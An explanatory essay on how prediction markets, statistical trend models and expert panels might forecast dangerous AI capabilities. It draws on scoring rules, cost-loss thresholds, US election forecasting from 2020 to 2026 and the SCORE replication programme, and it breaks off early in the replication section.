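# Markets, Statistical Models and Expert Panels as Early Warning of Dangerous AI Capabilities

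## Early warning and three ways to forecast

In AI policy, early warning means forecasting when AI systems will become able to do serious harm, early enough for people to prepare. These abilities are called dangerous capabilities, and they include giving expert help with making a pathogen and carrying out cyberattacks without a human operator. Three methods, all older than this problem, are used to make such forecasts. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A statistical model is a formula, fitted to past data, that turns current data into a forecast. An expert panel is a selected group of people who each give probability estimates, with or without discussion, which an organiser then combines.

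A warning is useful because it gives people time to act. A company that expects its next model to help novices grow a virus can build safeguards first, or delay the release. A government can stock medicines or get vulnerable software patched. These measures take months, so a forecast needs lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the event.

A dangerous capability also exists before the public sees it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists and when a company deploys it. They argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is worrying from the day it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Language models drafted the report, written for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it. Waiting for direct proof also reduces the time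 left to respond. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that leading models now advance from week to week, while a large study of how much they help human volunteers with harmful tasks can take months. One way to gain lead time is for developers to report a capability before it reaches the level where its risk becomes unacceptable, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends.

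### Prediction markets

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.30, the price implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the probability is 40% expects to gain $0.10 on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think it is below 30% sell. People with relevant information have a reason to trade on it, but they don't have to explain their trades, so the price doesn't show the reasons behind the forecast.

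How far one purchase moves the price depends on who takes the other side. In a continuous double auction, traders post offers and deal with one another, and when few of them turn up the price goes stale. The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative in which an automated market maker always stands ready to trade, at a price set by a formula:

price of yes = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

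Here y and n are the numbers of yes and no shares sold so far, $100 is what a winning share pays, and b sets how hard the price is to move. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes such a market in the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. With b at 250, a new question opened at $50. Someone who bought 100 yes shares moved the price to $59.87 and paid an average of about $55 a share. If she believed the event had a 60% chance, she had spent roughly $5,500 on shares worth $6,000 to her and had no reason to buy more. At these settings, the market maker can lose up to b × ln 2 × $100, or about $17,300, on each question. In a real-money market, the sponsor has to put up that amount to get a forecast.

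Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of the two types of market to forecast 147 questions. Error scores were 14% lower in the market with a market maker. The gap was widest on questions with few traders and early in a question's life, when a warning would still leave time to act.

On a real-money exchange, traders put up the money and the losers pay the winners. The Good Judgment Project used play money in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants needed a bachelor's degree, more than 80% were men, and their average age was 36. In the later seasons, those who made at least 25 forecasts each received a $250 gift certificate regardless of accuracy, so the incentive to be accurate came from the leaderboard. A market price can change with every trade, and Sarma and colleagues find that markets and similar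 crowd platforms react to news faster than annual surveys do.

### Statistical models

A modeller fits a curve to past values of something measurable and extends the curve forward. The best-known such measure for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

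Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it is easy to extend. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, or 21 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling and 15 months at five.

The past points scatter around the line, which gives the forecast an error band, and the probabilities come from that band. Suppose, for illustration, that the crossing date has a standard error of four months and a bell-shaped distribution. The chance of crossing is then about 16% within 17 months, 50% within 21 months and 84% within 25 months. These figures assume that the curve keeps its shape. Even a carefully computed band does not account for a breakthrough or a plateau.

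A long time horizon is also not in itself a danger. Someone has to connect the measurement to the harm, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a regression for the purpose:

U ~ β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

U is uplift, the gain in people's ability to do a harmful task when they have the AI system's help. Each BM is the system's score on a public test, and each β is a weight, the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Researchers would estimate the weights from human studies of older models, then apply them to a new model as soon as its test scores were available. The idea is sensible but so far only a proposal. The human studies are slow and probably few, so the weights could be unreliable for some time.

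Few people take part in this kind of forecasting. Research organisations such as METR and Epoch AI collect the data, and foundations pay for some of the modelling. Ajeya Cotra, for example, built an influential 2020 model of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. Updating a forecast takes little work once a new system has test results, but forecasters still use judgment to choose what to measure and which curve to fit.

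### Expert panels

In an expert panel, the organiser asks each member the same question and combines the answers into one number, often the median. Suppose five experts give 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 19.4%, so a government that had decided to act above 15% would act if it used the mean but not if it used the median. The median is the better summary if the fifth expert is unreliable, but it discards nearly everything she knows if she has seen a confidential test result.

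No formula for combining forecasts is correct in every case. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that reasonable rules for combining reports of 30% and 80% on the same question give results from 55% to 86%. Averaging is correct when only one of the reports describes the case and nobody knows which. Multiplying the odds is correct when the two reporters started from the same prior belief and then saw independent evidence, so it poorly suits experts who have all read the same papers.

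The prediction poll is closely related to the panel. It is a contest in which people state probabilities directly and receive scores, without trading. The Good Judgment Project ran polls alongside its markets and each season promoted the most accurate 2% of forecasters to an elite group of generalists called superforecasters. In the final season, Atanasov and colleagues compared elite and ordinary crowds, in markets and in polls, on 136 questions. Elite crowds had error scores 21% lower than ordinary crowds, though they were less than a third of the size. Markets and polls did not differ significantly in accuracy. Most returning superforecasters had chosen their own system, which makes the comparison between the two elite groups somewhat less reliable, but elite crowds did better than ordinary ones in both systems. The typical question in the tournament closed within three months, and the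 researchers do not extend their results to rare events or long-term trends.

The sponsor usually pays for an expert panel, and how quickly the panel can give warning depends on how often the sponsor asks for forecasts. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2060. In the next survey, a year later, it was 2047. Readers saw this 13-year change all at once because there was no survey in between. Panels can update more often than this. The Good Judgment Project let its poll members revise their forecasts at any time and recomputed the combined forecast daily.

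### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be scored once a question resolves, meaning that someone has settled whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

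Two separate skills go into a good average. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Imagine ten questions, of which two turn out yes, and three forecasters:

| Forecaster | On the two that happened | On the eight that did not | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
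| A | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| B | 50% | 50% on two, 0% on six | 0.100 |
| C | 10% | 1% | 0.162 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, because events given 20% happened 20% of the time, but has no discrimination, meaning the forecasts don't separate the events that happened from those that didn't. B is equally well calibrated and narrowed the field to four. C scores worst because its probabilities for the events that happened were far too low, yet it separated the two groups perfectly. Someone who knew that C forecasts too low could set the alarm at 5% and catch both events with no false alarms.

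That kind of error can often be corrected. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says in its guide to checking forecasts that a biased forecast may still discriminate well, and that recalibrating it can then improve it. A lack of discrimination is harder to correct afterwards. Atanasov and colleagues found that elite crowds of superforecasters and ordinary crowds had similar calibration errors, and that better discrimination accounted for the superforecasters' greater accuracy.

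The guide also warns that rare events make a good Brier score easy to get without skill. If something happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who says 1% every time averages 0.0099 without distinguishing one case from another. Comparing that score with the score from always predicting the base rate, the frequency of such events in the past, corrects for this, but a stable result then requires many more cases.

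### When to act on a warning

Decision-makers usually need a probability to decide whether to act, so they set a warning threshold, the probability above which they will act. A forecast above the threshold raises an alarm. An event that occurs without an alarm is a miss, and an alarm with no event is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The best threshold depends on the cost of acting and the loss it would prevent. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) set out the rule for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L, which may include human suffering if someone can quantify it. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of the loss. With it, the cost is C whatever happens. The safeguard is therefore worth using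 when pL > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and the loss it prevents is 100, so the threshold for building it is 2%. The true probability of the loss is 5%, but one forecaster says 1% and another says 5%. A decision-maker who trusts the 1% forecast does nothing and faces an expected loss of 5 units, while one who trusts the 5% forecast builds the safeguard and spends 2. Trusting the wrong forecast therefore leaves the decision-maker worse off by 3 units on average, which is more than the safeguard costs.

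This hardly changes the Brier score. The first forecaster's expected score is 0.05 × 0.99² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0491, and the second's is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, which is 0.0016 lower.

The reason is that the Brier score is a kind of average over decision-makers. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains it as the average loss from wrong decisions, with every threshold from 0 to 1 weighted equally. Only people whose thresholds lie between 1% and 5% would decide differently on these two forecasts, and those thresholds cover just 4% of the range. According to *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026), the expected loss from a wrong decision is the gap between the true probability and the threshold, per unit of loss at stake, and the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2.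 Integrating 2 × (0.05 − t) over thresholds t from 0.01 to 0.05 gives exactly 0.0016.

A third forecaster, who says 9%, is also four points off and has the same expected Brier score as the one who said 1%. But 9% is above the threshold, so the safeguard gets built and the error does no harm. Average accuracy and usefulness as a warning are therefore different things, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished quality, the match between forecasts and what happened, from value, the benefit to people who use them. CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value.

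Other scores do better at low probabilities. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts more weight on extreme thresholds. In the worked case, the 1% forecast scores about 21% worse than the correct one under the logarithmic score, but only 3% worse under the Brier score. The logarithmic score's extra penalty relative to the correct forecast is also over three times as large for a forecast of 1% as for one of 9%. Flores and colleagues suggest instead averaging only over the thresholds that decision-makers could plausibly hold. That seems the natural choice for dangerous capabilities, provided people can agree on the range.

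Ordinary ways of improving a forecast can also backfire near a low threshold. Atanasov and colleagues sharpened their polls by pushing combined forecasts away from 50%, by an amount tuned on earlier questions. This is common practice because crowds' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. The formula they used for ordinary teams turns 5% into 1.2%, which is harmless on a typical tournament question but would cancel the safeguard in the case above.

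The value of a weather forecast also depends on who uses it. Palmer and Richardson compared the value of two ECMWF forecasts of heavy rain in the European summer of 2014 for users with different cost-loss ratios (C/L). The centre's single high-resolution forecast gave users with very low or very high ratios no value beyond that of the base rate. The probabilities from its ensemble, a set of many parallel runs, helped a much wider range of users. ECMWF's *Predictability and economic value* explains that one score cannot serve users with different ratios, because value depends on the base rate and C/L as well as on hits and false alarms. Anyone with an inexpensive safeguard against a catastrophe has a low ratio.

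L is the loss that the safeguard would *still* prevent, so it shrinks as time runs out. If a late start means the safeguard averts only 30 of the 100 units, the threshold rises from 2% to 6.7%, and a 5% warning that would have justified action in the spring no longer does in the autumn. If L is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%. Nobody has a track record that shows they can tell 0.01% from 0.05%, so the decision-maker would always act and the forecast would add nothing. Sarma and colleagues raise a related objection, that pointing to catastrophic losses can justify almost any amount of precaution, while the harms of preparing too early (rules that favour large incumbents, research that nobody does) are diffuse and easy to leave out of C. Forecasting is useful between these extremes, where a believable change in the probability would carry it across the threshold.

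At least one AI early-warning method has been properly tested. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes small networks, similar to language models, in which a known internal mechanism forms before a particular ability appears. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the mechanism formed, which gave a warning about 15% of training in advance. The predicted intervals contained the actual step in 39 of 40 cases, and there were no false alarms in 33 cases designed to provoke them. A cruder version of the signal failed all ten trials in one class of such cases. The ordinary training curve could be used to rank the runs by when the ability would appear but gave no lead time, so a strong correlation alone would have been misleading. The paper proposes reporting lead time and false alarms together as a minimum standard for any early-warning claim, and most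 forecasts of dangerous capabilities fall far short of it. The paper does not establish that the method works on frontier models.

### What makes AI harder

Ranking forecasters takes many resolved questions, but the most important questions resolve late, rarely or never, so forecasters have almost no track record on them. AI companies hold much of the best evidence and keep it secret, including unreleased test results and logs of how much AI research their systems already do. These companies also write many of the capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Many of the people who know enough to forecast well stand to gain from a particular answer through their jobs, investments or reputations.

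## The US elections of 2024 and 2026

Elections avoid most of these difficulties, so they show how each method performs in good conditions. The results come on a known date, most of the evidence is public, and forecasters have applied markets, models and expert ratings to the same races for years. The markets have also become large. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) puts trading on the 2024 presidential winner at about $3.6 billion on Polymarket, an offshore exchange, and more than $250 million on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange.

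### Markets against polls

The argument over whether markets beat polls long predates these exchanges. In 1988, the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange with a limit of $500 per trader. Berg, Nelson and Rietz later compared its prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and its advantage was larger further from election day. People still cite these figures as proof that markets beat pollsters, for example in *Skin in the Game*, a partisan newsletter essay by Amuse on X.

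The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that the comparison was unfair. A poll measures how people would vote today, while a market price is a forecast of how they will vote on election day. Early leads tend to shrink, so turning a July poll into a forecast requires discounting the lead. When Erikson and Wlezien made this adjustment, the polls did as well as the market or better. Wlezien still holds this view, and told Undark (2026) that he uses prediction markets but finds such comparisons "kind of silly".

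A candidate's chance of winning depends heavily on both her expected vote share and the uncertainty around it. Suppose polls put her at 51% of the two-party vote, and forecasts at that stage have typically missed by about 2 points (one standard deviation). Her chance of winning is about 69%. Earlier in the campaign, when the typical miss is 4 points, the same 51% gives her a 60% chance. If the polls put her at 52% and the typical miss is 2 points, her chance is 84%. A modeller's choice that shifts the vote share by one point can therefore change the probability by more than the gap between a market and a model.

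Statistical models of elections make this conversion every day, so comparing markets with them is fairer than comparing markets with raw polls. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) compared *The Economist*'s model of the 2020 presidential election with prices on PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract. The comparison covered 13 competitive states over 216 days. The average Brier scores were almost the same, 0.1523 for the model and 0.1539 for the market, but the market was much more accurate in April and the model was somewhat more accurate from September onwards. The model gave the losing candidate a high probability of winning Florida and North Carolina, while the market gave the winner too low a probability in Minnesota and New Hampshire.

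The study contains more than 2,800 daily forecasts from each source, but they concern only 13 linked events. On the eve of the election, the model gave Biden a 97% chance of winning Wisconsin, which he won by fewer than 21,000 votes. A narrow loss there would have made the model look much worse.

Market prices were also unreliable when an outcome was nearly certain. On November 8, after news organisations had called six contested states for Biden, PredictIt prices still implied only an 86% to 93% chance that he had won them. Some traders were convinced that the results would be overturned. This is a serious defect for anyone with a low warning threshold, because a price of 10% on such an exchange could mean that an event has almost no chance of happening.

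### Three models and a market in 2024

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared Polymarket with three models of the 2024 elections, from FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin. The comparison covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. Polymarket was the only exchange that listed a broad range of these contracts from early August to election day.

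Their test uses a hypothetical trader who believes one of the models, starts with a budget and bets at the market's prices. Suppose the model's probability is 60% and the contract costs $0.50. She buys contracts, but fewer the more cautious she is. Under the common assumption of logarithmic utility, each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, and she puts (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 20%, of her wealth into the contract. If the model later drops to 55% and the price has not moved, her target falls to 10% and she sells half. A profit at the end suggests that the model contained information the price lacked. Her profit depends on how cautious she is, but Sethi and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed the same over a wide range of assumptions.

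Crane and Strumpf prefer this test because the average daily Brier score can reward a model for its mistakes. They describe what looks like a case of this. Silver's model lowered Kamala Harris's polling averages by one or two points to adjust for a temporary rise after the Democratic convention in August. The rise never came, so the adjustment made flat polls count in Trump's favor. The model's probability of a Trump win drifted up for two weeks and then drifted back, and no market price did the same.

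Trump won, so the model's temporary rise toward him improved its average score. If a model rises from 50% to 62% and the event later happens, its score for each day at 62% improves from 0.25 to 0.14, even if the rise was an error that anyone could have expected to reverse. The imaginary trader buys when the model's forecast rises and sells when it falls, so she makes nothing from such an error if the market price hasn't moved.

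Another advantage, Sethi said in an interview with Barnard College (2024), is that researchers can apply the test before anyone knows the result. This could be useful for questions that take years to resolve. Until the event, though, a profit only means that prices moved towards the model's forecast, and both could still be wrong.

None of the three models beat the market on the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. According to Barnard College (2025), where Sethi teaches, fewer people bet on these races than on the presidency, which attracted many informed bettors.

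Andrew Gelman, a Columbia statistician who worked on *The Economist*'s model, argues in a blog post about the study that its results are still a sample of one election. He thinks his own team would have scored better if it had adopted a colleague's more complex version of the model, so the ranking may depend on a single modelling choice. He would also rather ask where each method does better than declare a winner. He expects markets to be better at using one-of-a-kind information, and models to be better at using numerical data from a continuing process, such as deciding how far to move a forecast after a surprising poll.

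### How much the money matters

Crane and Strumpf's own comparison covers the last month of the 2024 campaign and uses trading data that Kalshi supplied. The scores below are average daily Brier scores.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | *The Economist* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 state and district contracts | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
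| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | none |

On the presidency, Polymarket scored 0.166 (lower is better), ahead of Kalshi, while PredictIt was behind Kalshi at 0.219. The best of the three models, Silver Bulletin, scored 0.241, so every market beat every model on the national race.

That result is weak evidence because the national race is one event. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over the month, and the models' forecasts were 50% or 51%. If someone had thought beforehand that 59.5% and 50% were equally likely to be the right probability, Trump's win should raise her confidence in the higher number from 50% to 59.5/(59.5 + 50), or about 54%.

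Crane and Strumpf also ran a simpler version of the profit test, in which the trader buys one contract a day on whichever side the model favours. Traders following the three models would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar they staked on the national race. These losses came mostly from repeating the same losing bet on Harris about 30 times, so they are weaker evidence against the models than their size suggests.

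In the House districts, by contrast, FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi. Kalshi had the better score in only four of the 24 districts, and a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight would have made 58 cents on each dollar. Under $10,000 was traded on the average district, so nobody could earn much by studying one closely. This fits what Sethi and colleagues found in less visible races. The contracts had also been open for only six days, and Crane and Strumpf concede that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from that of one unusually bad week.

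Some critics in 2024 also worried that the markets leaned towards Trump because of who was trading. The traders were unusual. On Kalshi, 86% were men and half were under 30. But the areas the money came from voted only 28% Republican, and people who traded just once put 73% of their money on Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Prices therefore depended on a small group of heavy traders, who seem to have been after profit. Betting on the 2026 midterms was concentrated too, with 1% of accounts behind 68% of trading volume by August, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026).

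### Comparing the exchanges

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) gives a less favorable picture of the markets. Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and counted a contract as right if its price pointed to the correct outcome better than chance. By that measure, PredictIt, the smallest of the three exchanges and the one with the tightest betting limits, was right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket.

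But the exchanges did not list comparable contracts. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), written by a colleague of Clinton and Huang, explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket also took bets on niche questions, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would use a particular word in a speech. These markets were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for contract type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

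Differences in the mix of questions can easily produce gaps of this size. For example, an exchange that is right on 93% of ordinary election contracts and 55% of novelty ones would be right on only 78% overall if novelties made up 40% of its list, with no loss of skill on elections.

The measure is also crude because it counts a price of 51% and a price of 99% equally if the event happens. Crane and Strumpf compared Brier scores, where lower is better, on identical contracts over the same days and found no advantage for PredictIt. PredictIt scored 0.193 in Georgia and Wisconsin against Kalshi's 0.182, and 0.119 in two Senate races against Kalshi's 0.117. The 93% figure is poor evidence that small, capped exchanges forecast better.

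Clinton and Huang also found that prices for the same event differed between exchanges and that their daily changes were only weakly correlated, which is harder to explain away. If traders were using all the available information, these prices should have been close together and moved together. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Harris win and a Trump win did not add up to $1. Anyone who can buy both for less than $1 in total is certain of a profit before fees, and in an efficient market other traders would quickly remove that opportunity. These opportunities became more common in the final two weeks.

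Fees and trading limits may partly explain the price gaps between exchanges. PredictIt, for example, took 10% of traders' profits and limited their stakes, so closing a gap of a few cents was often not worth the trouble. Whatever the cause, if a government's warning threshold is 5% and two exchanges are at 4% and 7%, its decision depends on which exchange the official checks.

After accounting for the type of event, Clinton and Huang also found that markets with more trading were not more accurate. This seems to conflict with the House results in Crane and Strumpf, but the two studies use different measures and sets of contracts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The idea that more money makes a market more accurate is still plausible but not established.

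### The 2026 midterms

The next test of the methods was the election of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, Morris (2026) collected the final probabilities of a Democratic win.

| Forecaster | Method | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | Model | 98% | 79% |
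| Silver Bulletin | Model | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | Market | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | Market | 94% | 75.5% |
| *The Economist* | Model | 92–93% | about 50% |

Two other forecasters, VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ, were less confident about the House, at 89% and 84%. FiftyPlusOne had the best Brier score on the House, at 0.0003, against 0.003 for Polymarket and 0.004 for Kalshi. On the Senate, Silver Bulletin had the best score, at 0.032, followed by FiftyPlusOne with 0.043, Polymarket with 0.056 and Kalshi with 0.060.

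Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, which sells its forecasts to financial firms and political campaigns, so he was grading his own work. His arithmetic seems fine. The larger problem is that control of the two chambers provides only two outcomes to score, and the same national mood drives both. When one party wins both chambers, the forecaster most confident in that party gets the best score, whether the confidence came from skill or luck.

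The final numbers barely distinguish the leading forecasters. If the two results were independent, a Democratic sweep would have had a probability of 0.98 × 0.79, or 77%, on FiftyPlusOne's figures and 71% on Kalshi's, a ratio of only 1.09. Because the results are linked, the true ratio is probably nearer 1.05. Morris's finding that his model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on each of the 95 days from August 1 calls for the same caution. A forecaster who always gives the eventual winner a slightly higher probability will win every day, but every day is scored against the same two results. The models' Senate forecasts ranged from about 50% to 82%, a much wider spread than the gap between the best models and the markets, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between models and markets.

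Morris found that his model's forecasts for individual Senate races were better than Kalshi's on 94 of the 95 days and better than Polymarket's on 92. For individual House races, the markets were narrowly ahead for much of the summer, but his model overtook them in the autumn.

The main finding of *The New York Times*'s own analysis was that for most of the race the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators (quoted in Political Wire, *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). The markets did better near election day, as the polls and forecasts became stale. In a follow-up post, *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) adds that the analysis covered only individual races and ranked his model first over the whole cycle. He accepts that the markets beat it on those races in the final days. Williams (2026),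 in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, also reports that markets outperformed late polls in picking the winners of several key races, although this is again the comparison with raw polls that Erikson and Wlezien objected to.

Greater accuracy in the last few days is of little use as early warning, because a campaign can't move much money or staff by then, just as a company can't build a safeguard that quickly. Accuracy earlier in the race matters more, but the method that was better at that stage changed between elections. One year's results could not have been used to choose the better method for the next. In 2020 the market was better in the spring and the model in the autumn. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) reports that during the 2022 campaign, PredictIt's price for a Republican Senate was 72% when FiveThirtyEight's model had the race as a toss-up; Democrats kept the chamber.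 In 2026 the models did at least as well as the markets for most of the race, and the markets were more accurate at the end.

Race raters, such as the Cook Political Report, are the closest thing elections have to an expert panel. They follow individual contests and sort them into categories such as "toss-up", "lean" and "likely". Morris reports that over the whole campaign his model had better Brier scores than the raters on control of both chambers, and was better calibrated on individual seats than the average for models and raters.

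Scoring raters this way requires someone to convert their words into probabilities, and the probabilities chosen affect the score. Suppose that Democrats win eight of ten races rated "lean Democratic". The same ratings get an average Brier score of 0.183 if "lean" counts as 65%, and 0.163 if it counts as 75%. An expert panel that states probabilities avoids this problem, so the raters' poor performance in 2026 is only weak evidence against panels.

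### Upsets before the midterms

Earlier in 2026, the markets favored three candidates who lost. In August, Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong, so the traders seem to have shared the pollsters' mistake. In June, the exchanges gave Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of getting through the first round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, and he came third. In May, Kalshi gave Thomas Massie, a Kentucky congressman, similar odds of winning his primary, which he lost.

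Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that heavy favourites, some given odds as high as 90%, had also lost abroad, in Brazil and Serbia. Traders appeared to have been wrong about Israel's next prime minister too, and three days after the polls closed they still disagreed about who it would be.

Kalshi's founders responded to the criticism over Wisconsin by saying that "5% is not 0%". They have a point, because if a price of 95% is accurate, one such favourite in 20 should lose, and among 20 unrelated favourites the chance of at least one upset is 64%. Journalists write about the upsets and ignore the favourites who win, so a list of failures can't establish that prices overstate favourites' chances. Telling whether these favourites really lose 5% or 10% of the time would require results from roughly 80 unrelated contests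 at that price.

Still, the defence would work equally well for a badly calibrated market. The margin also matters, because if Hong had won by half a point, people would have counted the forecast as a success, even though the expectation of an easy win would have been almost as wrong. The difference between a 5% and a 15% chance of a Crowley victory could also have determined whether preparing for one was worthwhile. A handful of dramatic cases cannot show which figure was right, even in elections, where cases are plentiful.

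### Why elections suit all three methods

Polls are frequent and measure nearly the same thing as the election itself. Modellers can update their forecasts whenever a new poll appears, traders can react to it within minutes, and raters can check their impressions against it. Models also need past elections to estimate how far polls usually miss and how errors in neighbouring states are related. Many past elections are available, and each congressional election adds results from 435 House districts.

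Because the election date is fixed, traders know when they will get their money back and have less reason to demand a discount for waiting. Everyone also knows how much lead time a forecast offers, and researchers can compare forecasts that different methods made 90 days or one day before the vote. Because the relevant information is public, an outsider with a laptop can build a competitive model or make an informed bet. Once the votes are counted, there is usually little argument about who won, though a question about who will *govern* can be harder to settle, as the Israeli contract showed.

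The methods also influence one another. Traders read the polls and the models, and some pay for their own polls. On Morris's podcast, he and Sethi discussed a French trader who bet heavily on Trump in 2024 and had commissioned private surveys. Agreement between the methods is therefore less reassuring than it looks. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) used the markets in September to check whether the polls were overstating the Democrats' lead. The prices agreed with the polls, but he concluded that they didn't seem to add much. If the polls had been wrong, the markets might well have been wrong too, as happened in Wisconsin.

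Sethi expects that markets would become more volatile and less accurate if public polling grew scarce. New York's historical betting markets are a partial counterexample. Crane and Strumpf note that these markets picked the winner of nearly every presidential election between 1884 and 1940, mostly before modern polling existed. But the bettors were forecasting a familiar event with a fixed date, and many were well connected in finance.

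Markets have a clear advantage when something happens that a model was not built to handle. When Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, modellers needed several weeks to revise their forecasts, while the exchanges kept producing probabilities throughout. An unexpected advance in AI could likewise leave a fitted trend line out of date until someone revised it. But traders in a market on a dangerous capability would have far fewer public measurements to use than election traders do, and the market might attract little money, which would make it more like Kalshi's contracts on House districts than its presidential contract.

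## Predicting which scientific studies replicate

A published scientific claim can stay unsettled for decades, because someone has to repeat the study to check it and few researchers do. Election forecasts, by contrast, can be scored on a fixed date without anyone having to run a study. Forecasts about dangerous capabilities are more like scientific claims, since nobody can score them until somebody pays for the test. A study replicates if a repeat with new data gives the same result, which usually means an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

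In 2019 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began funding a trial of markets, panels and statistical models for predicting which studies replicate. Adam Russell, then a manager at the agency, came up with the programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). The New York Times (2026) reports that he wanted a kind of credit score for science, so that people could tell which findings were solid enough to base a policy on.

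### The SCORE programme

The programme involved 865 researchers and took claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The centre, a non-profit, coordinated the sampling and the repeat studies. Two teams collected forecasts from people, and three built software to generate forecasts.

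*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that few of the claims were tested. Of the 3,900 papers, 1,500 were eligible for a repeat study. Researchers started work on 198 and finished 164, about 4% of the original sample. Of those 164 papers, 49% replicated. A base rate this close to half is useful for comparing forecasters, because nobody can get a good Brier score by always predicting the base rate.

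The 164 papers were not a random sample, since researchers took on the studies they had the means and expertise to repeat. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers but 35% of those with completed replications. The replication rate also depended on how success was defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%, so a forecaster who was perfectly calibrated on one criterion could be badly wrong on another.

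### Traders and discussion groups

Replication Markets, one of the two teams that used human forecasters, ran surveys with rewards for good forecasts and then prediction markets on the same claims.

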